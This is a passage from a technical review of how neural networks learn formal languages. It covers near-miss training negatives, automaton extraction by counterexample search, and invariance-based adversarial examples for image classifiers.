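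The best networks of all three architectures scored 0.93. Butoi and colleagues looked at the examples with the highest loss and found strings in the right format but with the wrong final digit. The published numbers suggest that most of these networks had learned only that a final digit must be there.

About 38 per cent of single edits to a member of up to 40 symbols produce a string with the right format and the wrong digit. Once strings with more edits are included and discarded members are allowed for, these wrong-digit strings should make up about 7 per cent of all examples, so a network that accepts everything in the right format would score about 93 per cent. If $K$ had started at 0, that network would score above 95 per cent. All three architectures scored 93 per cent on their own training data when trained without extra objectives.

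These networks scored about 0.91 on the short validation set, but their losses are more informative. A network would have a loss of about 0.25 on that set if it recognized the format and gave every well-formed string a probability of membership equal to the true share of members among well-formed strings. The selected transformer, simple RNN and LSTM had losses of 0.250, 0.255 and 0.257.

Butoi and colleagues tried larger networks, more adversarial examples and more training data on this language, and none solved the problem. They mention this in a footnote without giving numbers, so it isn't clear how many near-misses they added. Still, it is the most direct evidence in FLaRe that training on near-misses can fail. The 10,000 training strings already included several hundred that contradict the shortcut.

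A lack of memory can't explain the recurrent networks' failure. In earlier experiments by Delétang and colleagues, simple RNNs and LSTMs perfectly solved a related task in which they had to output the final position themselves. In that task, the network receives the correct position for every training string. In FLaRe, a negative label on a well-formed string indicates only that the given digit is wrong, and the network must also learn to check the format.

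### Loss near the language, and extra length

Butoi and colleagues plotted the transformer's loss against edit distance for Dyck-(2,3) and Repeat 01. In both plots, the loss peaked near one and two edits, where it was often above $\log 2$, the threshold above which the transformer's answer is wrong.

The 50 negatives for each language range in length from 0 to 500. On average, 50 negatives from FLaRe's sampler include about 13 strings made with one edit and six or seven made with two. About 46 of the 50 are longer than anything in the training set. Repeat 01 and Dyck-(2,3) are also among the four languages on which the transformer's loss rose noticeably with length; on most of the others it stayed fairly stable. The plots therefore show a difference between near and distant strings mostly at lengths beyond those in the training set, and can't show whether near-misses remain hard at lengths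 within the training range.

Scores on shorter strings help separate the effect of near-misses from the effect of length. On 1,000 new Dyck-(2,3) strings of up to 40 symbols, the selected transformer scored 0.968 when trained only to recognize the language. One-edit strings make up roughly 13 per cent of all examples, so even if every error fell on one of them, the transformer would still have classified about three quarters of them correctly. The same network scored 0.585 on strings of up to 500 symbols. Most of its errors on this language therefore arise when the strings get longer.

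Repeat 01 can't be tested this way, because it has no unseen members of up to 40 symbols. The transformer's score of 100 per cent on the short validation set is weak evidence that it learned the rule. Only 840 non-members of up to 40 symbols are one edit from the language, and by the sampler's probabilities roughly two thirds of them should appear in the training data, so a network could do well by memorizing many of them.

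The best transformer scored 0.86 on the long Repeat 01 test, which is consistent with a network that classifies distant strings correctly but near-misses incorrectly. A recognizer that wrongly accepted every string made with one edit, and made no other mistakes, would score about 0.87. The average transformer scored 0.72, so it must have made other errors too.

A cleaner experiment would plot loss against distance separately for each string length, with enough strings at every distance. It would show whether near-misses get harder as strings get longer while distant strings stay easy, as the earlier calculation about diluted attention predicts for a fixed attention pattern.

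### Supervision at every symbol

A recognizer normally gets one bit of feedback per string, at the end. Butoi and colleagues tested two auxiliary objectives that add feedback at every position of the positive examples. With a language modelling loss, the network also predicts the next symbol. With a next-symbol loss, it predicts the whole set of symbols that could come next in some member:

$$\text{Next}_L(u) = \{\,a : uav \in L \text{ for some string } v\,\} \cup \{\text{end} : u \in L\}$$

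Here $u$ is the part of the string read so far, and "end" means the string may stop there. The total loss is the recognition loss plus the two auxiliary losses, each multiplied by a weight drawn at random between 0.01 and 10 for every run. Neither auxiliary loss applies to negative examples.

The next-symbol sets contain much of the information that near-misses would provide. For example, after the first 01 in the member 010101, the set contains 0 and "end" but not 1, so no member begins with 011. That excludes the near-miss 011101. In the same way, the sets for this one positive example exclude all six strings that differ from it by one replacement. In parity, both symbols are always allowed, but "end" is allowed only after an odd number of 1s. The sets therefore show the running parity after every symbol, much as a scratchpad does, except that the network can't read its earlier answers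 back.

Ordinary language modelling provides less information because it uses only the symbol that came next in each example. If a 0 comes next in one example, the network can't infer from it that a 1 would have been impossible.

On parity, the next-symbol loss made a large difference:

| Parity | Up to 40 symbols, selected run | Up to 500 symbols, selected run | Up to 500 symbols, mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
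| Transformer, recognition only | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Transformer, with next-symbol loss | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Simple RNN, recognition only | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Simple RNN, with next-symbol loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, recognition only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| LSTM, with next-symbol loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

All rows use the short validation set, and the selected run is the one with the lowest validation loss. No simple RNN learned parity from recognition alone. With the next-symbol loss, some runs learned it perfectly and others stayed near chance, so the mean is 0.71. The transformer also improved on short strings, from 0.60 to 0.95, but hardly at all on long ones.

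The transformers show this pattern across most of FLaRe. In 14 languages, the selected transformer trained only for recognition scored below 100 per cent on new strings of up to 40 symbols. Adding the next-symbol loss raised that score in 13 of them. On strings of up to 500 symbols, however, the mean over ten runs rose in only four of the 14 and fell in the other ten. In Cycle Navigation, for example, the only digit in the next-symbol set after each move is the one for the current position. Adding the loss raised the selected transformer's accuracy on short strings from 0.946 to 0.987, so it had evidently learned to check many of the digits. On long strings, it scored only 0.767, well below the 0.93 achievable by checking the format alone.

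The extra supervision does not reliably help recurrent networks either. On Cycle Navigation, it did not get them past 0.93, except for one LSTM that gained a fraction of a point. Language modelling lowered the LSTM's mean accuracy on parity from 0.66 to 0.60. However, the simple RNN learned Even Pairs, the language of binary strings whose first and last symbols match, only in runs that had the extra supervision.

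For each language, architecture and validation set, Butoi and colleagues list the training objective that produced the reported score. Recognition alone was best in 50 of these 108 cases, the next-symbol loss alone in 31, and objectives that included language modelling in the remaining 27. Some of these wins mean little because several objectives reached the same accuracy. The next-symbol loss requires knowing which symbols are valid at each point. A DFA supplies this information, but there may be no way to obtain it for data without a known grammar.

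### Larger networks

Size made little difference within the range Butoi and colleagues tested. They trained networks with about 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 parameters for recognition alone, and took the best of ten runs at each size. The transformer scored 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85 on Repeat 01, and 0.54 at every size on parity. Across 16 languages and three architectures, a larger network beat the earlier best score by more than a percentage point only twice, for the transformer on modular arithmetic and the LSTM on sorting digits. They conclude that the limits come from architecture more than size. But all these networks were very small, so the results can't show how models with millions or billions of parameters would behave.

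### What share of the training data should be near-misses?

FLaRe's networks all trained on the same mixture of random and edited negatives, so the benchmark can't show how much the edited ones helped. Comparing it with MLRegTest doesn't isolate their effect either, because van der Poel and colleagues trained only on random strings, but their languages, string lengths, training-set sizes and network settings also differed. A controlled comparison would vary only the share of near-misses among the negatives, keeping the positives, the lengths and the number of strings the same. Neither benchmark paper includes one, apart from the footnote on Cycle Navigation.

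More near-misses could also do harm if they replaced distant negatives. A network trained on Repeat 01 with only members and one-replacement strings could learn to reject a string only when exactly one symbol is wrong. That rule fits all the training data but accepts most even-length strings that are far from the language.

*Pairing Orthographically Variant Literary Words to Standard Equivalents Using Neural Edit Distance* (2024) reports such a comparison for a different task, matching unusual spellings to standard words. It compares random negatives, negatives only a few edits from the word in question, and a mixture of both. On FCE, a dataset of spelling and usage errors, random negatives gave the best results however many the model received. This was unexpected, because the errors in FCE are themselves only a few edits from the correct words, and a model has to choose among close candidates.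 On the other dataset, GB, the mixture worked best.

The paper suggests that the difference comes from the positive examples. In GB, these leave more doubt about which small changes are likely, so close negatives add more information. The best mixture for a formal language may similarly depend on how much the positives already reveal. In Repeat 01, a few members show the whole pattern but not whether exceptions are allowed, and near-misses show that they are not. In parity, random negatives are already one edit from the language, so choosing close ones adds nothing.

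## Searching a trained network for strings it misclassifies

Border pairs and edited negatives still come from a sampler, so a test reveals an error only if the sampler draws a string the network misclassifies. A search uses the network's answers so far to choose which strings to try next. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) searched an LSTM trained to recognize email addresses. The LSTM had classified all 2,000 of its test strings correctly, but within seconds they found that it accepted 25.net as an email address.

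### Using the network as a teacher

Their method runs Angluin's algorithm for learning a DFA, known as L*, with the trained network as the teacher. The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. In an equivalence query, L* proposes a DFA and asks for a counterexample, a string on which the DFA is wrong. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the network, whatever language the network was supposed to learn. (The learner can also be a language model that proposes regular expressions, as in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026).)

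Suppose the network has learned Repeat 01. L* starts with very short strings and finds that the network accepts the empty string and 01 but rejects 0, 1 and 00. A two-state DFA fits these answers. Its start state is accepting, and both symbols lead from there to a rejecting state. In the rejecting state, 0 keeps the DFA there and 1 returns it to the start. But this DFA accepts 11, which the network rejects, so 11 is a counterexample.

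L* now repeats its queries with a 1 added to the end of each string. It had not distinguished the strings 0 and 1 before, but the network accepts 01 and rejects 11, so they must lead to different states. The next proposal is the exact DFA for Repeat 01, including the dead state. L* reaches it using the network's answers on only 11 different strings, none longer than three symbols. If the network also wrongly accepts 01101, none of those answers reveals the error, so finding it depends on the equivalence query.

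No one can compare a DFA with a network on infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the comparison. They divide the network's possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton, the abstraction. A program then explores the abstraction and the proposed DFA in parallel and looks for two kinds of conflict:

- **The network and the proposal classify a string differently.** The string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
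- **Two strings end in the same region but in different states of the proposal.** L* never proposes a DFA with redundant states, so some continuation makes the proposal accept one string and reject the other. The abstraction gives both extended strings the same label, so it and the proposal can't both be right. The program runs both through the network. If the network disagrees with the proposal on either, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

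A counterexample is a string on which the network and the DFA proposed by L* disagree, so the string's correct label is needed to tell which of them is wrong. If L* proposes the correct DFA for the target language, the next counterexample must be an error by the network. L* then revises its proposal away from the correct DFA, so later counterexamples can again be strings that the network classifies correctly.

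This happened with an LSTM trained on strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct DFA after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted aca11. That string lacks 2, 3, 4 and 5, which puts it four edits from the language. The search therefore also finds errors that are not near-misses. The network had classified eight of the next 12 counterexamples correctly.

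### Balanced parentheses

Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on strings of letters and balanced parentheses, which use an alphabet of 28 symbols. They trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings each, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep, until both networks classified every training string correctly. They then ran L* for up to 400 seconds. They answered its equivalence queries either with the search or by drawing up to 1,000 random strings of each length, starting with the shortest.

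| Network | Counterexample | Search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | first | `))`, 2 symbols, 1.1 s | `))`, 2 symbols, 0.4 s |
| GRU | second | `(())`, 4 symbols, 1.2 s | `(()i)ma`, 7 symbols, 32.6 s |
| GRU | third | `((()))`, 6 symbols, 2.1 s | none |
| LSTM | first | `))`, 2 symbols, 1.4 s | `))`, 2 symbols, 1.5 s |
| LSTM | second | `(())`, 4 symbols, 1.6 s | `tg(gu()uh)`, 10 symbols, 57.5 s |
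| LSTM | third | `((()))`, 6 symbols, 3.1 s | `((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew`, 24 symbols, 231.5 s |

In all these cases, the network classified the counterexample correctly and the proposal did not. Each proposal handled nesting only up to some depth, and each counterexample added a level. Random sampling was slow because nested strings are rare. A random four-symbol string has a 1 in 614,656 chance of being `(())`.

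On the GRU, the search continued to deeper nesting, and its ninth counterexample was a string the network misclassified. The string has roughly 20 symbols, mostly a run of opening brackets followed by a run of closing ones, with the letter v in between. The GRU accepts it even though the brackets don't balance. The search took 10.7 seconds to find this string, after spending about 31 seconds on the first eight counterexamples. Random sampling found no misclassified strings.

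The GRU made this error even though it had trained on near-misses. About 43 per cent of its training strings were negatives, which Weiss and colleagues had made by slightly altering members of the language. They report no such error for the LSTM, but its extraction reached its time limit, so the LSTM may still make such errors.

### Near-misses that a perfect test score hid

The email network had trained on 40,000 strings. Besides 25.net, the search found two other strings that the network wrongly accepted, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, each in less than four seconds. All three strings lack the @ sign and are within two edits of a valid address. For example, 2hs.net needs one insertion to become 2@hs.net. Given 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one both methods started with.

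The test set had also contained negatives made by editing valid addresses, with up to nine changes each. This method produces only near-misses around the sampled addresses, which may explain why the test missed 25.net. Weiss and colleagues generated the addresses with names and domains of two to eight symbols, so the shortest possible address had nine symbols, as in ab@cd.com. Although 25.net is close to the language, it has only six symbols and is therefore at least three edits from any address they could have generated.

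### What the extraction guarantees

Every counterexample is genuine, because the program runs the string through the network before returning it. Each state of the extracted DFA also reflects a real difference in how the network treats some strings. But the search can stop too early. The proposal and the abstraction may agree while the network differs from both, and Weiss and colleagues don't guarantee otherwise.

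The extraction recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages. Once, it accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars from trained GRUs in under two seconds each.

Extraction time depends on how well the network has learned. L* quickly extracts a small DFA from a network that follows a simple rule, but it adds states to account for a network's errors. On the email network, the DFA had reached 134 states after 178 seconds, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The method found individual errors easily but couldn't describe the whole set of strings the network accepted. It also requires access to the network's hidden states.

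### Trying every single edit

Wang and colleagues looked for the opposite error in their verification paper, where a network changes its answer although the edit preserved the label. They started from strings of 200 symbols that both the network and the correct DFA classified correctly. For each string, their algorithm goes through all strings within one edit, skips any that the DFA labels differently, and stops if the network changes its answer on one of the rest. The adversarial accuracy is the share of starting strings for which it finds no such failure. (The published pseudocode divides by the length of the strings, evidently a slip for the number of strings.)

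The tests covered five recurrent designs. The Elman network is the simple RNN described earlier. The second-order and multiplicative-integration (MI) networks combine the input and the hidden state by multiplication. Each score is an average over 30 trials, with 100 members and 100 non-members per trial.

| Tomita grammar | Starting strings | Second-order | Elman | MI | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
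| 3 | members | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | non-members | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | members | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | non-members | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | members | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7 | non-members | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Elman network's score of 0.04 on members of grammar 3 means that about 96 per cent of them had at least one edit that made the network misclassify them. The share of edits that cause errors can be much smaller. If each string has 300 label-preserving edits, and each edit independently has about a 1.1 per cent chance of causing an error, the score will be about 0.04.

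Wang and colleagues attribute the result to string length, since the networks had trained on short strings. The contrast with the perfect score on non-members is consistent with a network that rejects most strings of this length. If so, the few members it accepts are exceptions, and almost any edit to one could cause the network to reject it.

A network can score high and still misclassify near-misses. For example, a recognizer for grammar 7, $0^*1^*0^*1^*$, could accept all strings within two edits of a member, including the members themselves, and reject all others. It would score 1.00 on members, because it never rejects one after a label-preserving edit. It would also score 1.00 on random non-members of length 200. These have around 100 runs of equal symbols, and the grammar allows at most four, so they are still far outside the language after one edit and the recognizer still rejects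 them. But it would misclassify the non-member in every border pair.

Wang and colleagues left out grammars 1, 2, 5 and 6 because almost every one-character edit to a member takes it out of the language. For grammars 2, 5 and 6, every such edit does. For grammar 1, a string of 200 1s has 403 different neighbours at distance one, and only two of them, the strings of 199 and 201 1s, are members. Members of these grammars therefore have almost no label-preserving edits to test. Non-members do have such edits, so Wang and colleagues could have tested non-members alone.

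The procedure determines whether the network misclassifies any string one edit away from a string it examines, but gives no guarantee for strings outside the sample. A binary string of 200 symbols has between 403 and 602 neighbours at distance one, so checking one string takes up to about 600 runs of the network. Checking to distance two would take on the order of 100,000 runs. The procedure also needs an automaton that gives the correct labels.

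### Robustness certificates for sequences of numbers

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends extraction to sequences of numbers, such as prices, where the alphabet is infinite. A register automaton has finitely many states and a few registers that store numbers to compare with later ones. One register is enough to recognize strictly increasing sequences. It holds the previous number, and the automaton rejects the sequence if the next number isn't larger.

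For a given sequence, Hong and colleagues can check exactly whether the automaton gives a different label to any sequence within a chosen distance. They use a shortest-path search, much like the one for the distance to a regular language, but each node also records the contents of the registers. Suppose the automaton tests whether a sequence is strictly increasing, and only the last number may change. The nearest sequence to 1, 2, 5 that isn't strictly increasing is 1, 2, 2, so no change smaller than 3 affects the label. For 1, 2, 2.5, the threshold is 0.5. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of registers but exponential in that number.

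To compare the automaton with a network, the procedure draws 600 sequences from a reference distribution and allows the two to disagree on at most 30. For each sequence on which they agree, it searches for a nearby sequence that the automaton classifies differently. If it finds one, it runs the network on that sequence too. If the network's classification also changes, the procedure returns the sequence as evidence that the network isn't robust. Otherwise, the automaton was a poor copy of the network at that point, and the learner revises it.

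When the procedure accepts an automaton after one such round, Hong and colleagues can say with 95 per cent confidence that it agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of the distribution. Their second bound, with 600 samples and the same confidence, is that the two agree but the automaton is unstable on at most 0.5 per cent of sequences.

The certificate of robustness applies to the automaton, and Hong and colleagues note that the network may still change its answer on nearby strings. Even if the two agree on 90 per cent of the distribution, they may disagree on near-misses if the distribution rarely produces them, as random sampling rarely does for Repeat 01.

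A returned sequence doesn't prove that the network made an error. The procedure finds two nearby sequences that the network classifies differently, but a perfect network for Repeat 01 must also do this whenever an edit takes a member out of the language. Another version of the paper uses a query-based learner to test 144 combinations of language, network and distance measure. It reports 73 as non-robust, 19 as robust and 52 as inconclusive after about 15 hours of computation. The LSTM for $(ab)^*$ counts as non-robust under edit distance, although its test accuracy was 100 per cent. The 73 cases are therefore not a count of mistakes, which would require the correct label of each returned sequence.

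### Transformers

The abstraction of Weiss and colleagues requires a hidden state that the network updates after every symbol, which a transformer doesn't have. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) presents a method that uses only the network's accept or reject outputs, so it works on any recognizer. The method learns bracket languages by representing strings as trees, where each opening bracket is a node and its closing bracket is on a branch below it. For equivalence queries, it returns to random sampling, but samples trees. At the settings used for a transformer, a hypothesis passes the first query if it agrees with the network on 74 sampled trees, and each later query requires about 14 more trees than the one before.

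Da Silva and Yovine build on an earlier method for recurrent networks, which assumed that the network rejected every string with unmatched brackets, without testing any. That method could therefore return a perfect grammar for a network that accepted many such strings. The new method queries the network on these strings too. It made 24,228 such queries on 15 targets that reject all ill-matched strings by construction, and correctly found no errors.

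The newer method made 12,001 queries about ill-matched strings to a transformer trained to recognize balanced brackets of one type. The transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of these queries (79 per cent), of which 4,464 involved too many closing brackets and 5,071 too many opening ones. The older method, with a monitor added to record what it would have missed, found only 33 accepted strings in 78. Both methods extracted the correct grammar for balanced strings, so inspecting the grammar alone would not have revealed the errors.

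The learner chooses its queries based on earlier answers and keeps returning to areas where it has found errors, so the 79 per cent is not an error rate. Several trees can also spell the same string (two spell `((`, for example), so the 12,001 queries probably cover fewer distinct strings. Da Silva and Yovine do not report how many edits separate the accepted strings from the language, so it is unclear how many are near-misses.

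Each ill-matched string that the transformer accepts still proves that it doesn't recognize the language. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it does, because the queries don't cover the ill-matched strings evenly. The main results also cover only one transformer. Da Silva and Yovine left out a second one, which let each position attend only to earlier positions and rejected every non-empty string in the sample.

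## Comparison with adversarial examples for image classifiers

An image classifier can label a photo correctly and then change its answer when someone alters the pixels so slightly that people still see the same object. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A recognizer that accepts a near-miss makes the opposite mistake, because it keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. Research on image classifiers since 2018 has covered this mistake too, and it suggests that training a classifier to resist adversarial examples can cause it to miss more changes that do affect the correct answer.

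### Perturbation-based and invariance-based examples

The distinction comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) and relies on an oracle $O$, a function that returns the correct label of any input. For images, the oracle is a person or a vote among several people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) limited the size of the change and let the oracle also return $\bot$ for an image that people can't assign to any class.

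Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input it labels correctly, and $x^*$ an altered input at distance at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$.

| Kind of example | Classifier's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation-based | $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ | $O(x^*) = O(x)$ |
| Invariance-based | $f(x^*) = f(x)$ | $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$ and $O(x^*) \neq \bot$ |

Tramèr and colleagues call the first kind sensitivity-based. They assume that no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can alter the correct label, so their definition doesn't include a check of that label.

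Whenever a recognizer gives both strings of a border pair the same answer, the string it misclassifies is an invariance-based example made from the other. If a recognizer for Repeat 01 accepts both 0101 and 01101, then $x$ is 0101 and the near-miss 01101 is an invariance-based example at $\varepsilon = 1$. If it rejects both, then $x$ is 01101 and the invariance-based example is 0101.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same misclassified input can be invariance-based or perturbation-based, depending on which input was edited to produce it. Suppose a recognizer for "no aa" wrongly accepts baaab. If the original string was babab, which the recognizer correctly accepts, the edit changes the true label and baaab is invariance-based. It is perturbation-based if the original was baaaa, which the recognizer correctly rejects, because that edit preserves the label.

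They set no limit on the size of the change in their own image examples. They built an invertible network, which keeps all the information about an image but computes its class scores from only part of its final layer. They then combined the class scores of one image with the unused part of the final layer from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but got exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An approximate version of the method also worked on ResNet-152, a standard network.

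Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards features that predict the label but gives no incentive to use all of them. In one test, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74 per cent of test images without the pixel. It had learned to use the pixel instead of the digit's shape, much as a recognizer trained on random strings can rely on a shortcut. Extra loss terms that discouraged the invertible network from leaving class information in the ignored part cut its error on the same test from 57 to 35 per cent.

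### Changing a digit with about 26 pixels

Small label-changing edits are harder to construct for images than for strings, because no automaton can list them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, devised a method for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiments. The method makes no use of the classifier under test. Starting from an image of an 8, for example, it works as follows:

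1. Take training images of the other digits and rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly, which should leave each digit recognizable.
2. Find the resulting image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might show a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ substantially and group them into clusters.
4. Apply each combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to choose the most convincing result.

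The last two steps remove changes that don't affect the digit's identity and, on average, halve the number of altered pixels. Successful examples differed from the original by an average of 25.9 pixels, about 3 per cent of the image.

A second version may change every pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it moves each pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 towards an image of another digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an editor that enforced this limit.

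Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues report how often the changes altered the label people gave:

| Change | Made by algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say that a change counts as successful if at least 70 per cent of the judges agree on a new digit, but the 55 per cent figure is probably based on a looser rule. They report that people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images, agreed on the original for 34, and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The higher figure may include every image for which the new digit got the most votes, even if it fell short of 70 per cent. Both papers use that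 looser rule to select images for testing classifiers.

### Classifiers trained for robustness

Adversarial training is the most common defence against perturbation-based examples. At each step, an algorithm alters the training images within a fixed radius to increase the network's loss as much as it can, and the network then trains on the altered images with their original labels. This assumes that the changes never alter the correct label.

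Tramèr and colleagues compared classifiers on the images people had relabelled. The percentages are how often each classifier agreed with the new human label. Binary-ABS and the sparse Fourier classifier are two other designs meant to resist small changes.

| Change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained, radius 0.3 | Binary-ABS | Sparse Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 80% | 56% | 47% | 38% |
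| Any pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% | 27% |

The ordinary network did best in every row, but some of these percentages come from very few images. Only 21 images changed label at the 0.3 limit, so 33 per cent is seven images. The result in the first row also depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. In the 2019 paper, the baseline agreed with people on 54 per cent of these images, slightly less often than the adversarially trained network did. The adversarially trained network's score was the same in both papers.

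Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a series of networks with the same design at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered images, and even training at a radius below 0.1 made them agree less often than an undefended network did.

The harm also extends beyond the training radius, where the network is no longer protected. The network trained at 0.3 kept the original label on 92 per cent of images under perturbation-based attacks of that size, but on only 7 per cent at 0.4. Yet it still agreed with people on only 16 per cent of the images they had relabelled at 0.4.

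Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defence by Zhang and colleagues that has a mathematical guarantee. For 87 per cent of the MNIST test images, the network provably keeps the correct original label whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On the 100 algorithmic examples within that limit, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, it matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a constant label even on images where people see a different digit.

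### Why a constant answer forces errors

To prove this for a border pair, let $x$ and $y$ be its two strings, so that $d(x,y) = 1$ and $O(x) \neq O(y)$.

If $f$ gives the same answer to every string within one edit of $x$, then $f(x) = f(y)$.

Since the correct labels differ, $f$ is wrong on either $x$ or $y$.

If a recognizer has this property at every member of Repeat 01, then for each member it must either reject the member or accept every near-miss one edit away. A series of single edits can turn any string into any other, so a recognizer with the property at every string would have to give the same answer to all strings.

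The same argument applies to images, with a different distance. Tramèr and colleagues define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that moves $x$ into another class. If a classifier is correct at $x$ and gives the same answer everywhere within a radius of at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it must be wrong somewhere within that radius. If the radius is smaller, the classifier may still change its answer after larger changes that preserve the label.

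Robust accuracy, the usual score, doesn't reveal these errors. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that it compares the classifier's answer on an altered image with the label of the original, so it measures stability, not correctness. The search by Wang and colleagues can't reveal these errors either, because it skips edits that change the label.

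Ordinary test data may not reveal the errors either. A classifier can fit its training data and give the same label to everything within a given radius of each example only if no two examples with different labels are that close together. MNIST contains clean, centred digits and may have no halfway cases like the altered images. Random samples of long strings for Repeat 01 also contain almost no border pairs. FLaRe's training set does contain border pairs, so no recognizer can fit that set and also give every training string the same label as all strings one edit away from it.

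With photographs, the usual radius is smaller and the conflict affects fewer images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its range. Their best network gave the original label to 74 per cent of attacked images, and they predict that more computing power would raise this to about 90 per cent at most. In a small study, they estimated that people also give the original label only about 90 per cent of the time, because the other images no longer fit it. An oversized radius would then account for about 10 of the 26 percentage points the network missed, and most of the rest would be perturbation-based errors.

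No single radius suits every kind of change. Muthukumar and colleagues show that noise or blur can preserve an image's class even when another change of equal size, measured by the largest change to any pixel, alters the class. They propose measuring how far a change moves an image towards training images of other classes. Edit distance has the same problem, since babbb and baaab are both one edit from babab, but only babbb satisfies "no aa". Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself. A DFA for a regular language gives such a distance, with 0 between strings it labels alike and 1 between all others, but this requires already having the correct recognizer.

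Networks can also become excessively invariant without robust training. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually turned a picture of a goose into one of a Scottish terrier, choosing each step so that the network's confidence in "goose" stayed high. This worked on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. The final image looks almost identical to a real photograph of a terrier, so if the network labels that photograph correctly, the final image is also a perturbation-based adversarial example.

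### Adversarial training on both kinds

If training on perturbation-based examples makes a network too invariant, an obvious remedy is to add invariance-based examples with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), using 500 images made by the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues. Ten people labelled the images, and the most common answer became the training label. The team measured accuracy on ordinary test images, on 100 perturbation-based examples and on 100 invariance-based examples made by hand.

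| Training | Ordinary images | Perturbation-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Perturbation-based | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then invariance-based | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Perturbation-based, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding invariance-based examples to perturbation-based training recovered some of the lost accuracy, but no method beat the ordinary network's 80 per cent on invariance-based examples. Training on both kinds gave the best combined score when between 43 and 90 per cent of the attacks were invariance-based. The test used only 100 images of each kind, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores also fluctuated during training, and the combined method had earlier reached 87 and 76 per cent.

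The labels used in retraining mattered a great deal. When Rauter and colleagues repeated the retraining with labels taken from the images the algorithm had started from, the network with ordinary training got only 25.9 per cent of the invariance-based examples right, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 7.9 per cent. The experiment used one small network and one algorithm for making the training examples, so it doesn't show how well the remedy would work with more examples or on photographs.

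For strings, a DFA can label every edited example correctly, so training on label-changing and label-preserving edits together creates no contradictions.

### Where the comparison fails

A pixel can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest change to a string is one edit. Muthukumar and colleagues assume that every image has some radius, however small, within which its correct label stays the same. A small enough radius therefore avoids the conflict for images. For a string in a border pair, even a radius of one edit includes a string with the opposite label. Many attacks on images also follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to tiny changes in each pixel. A search through strings has to try whole edits instead.

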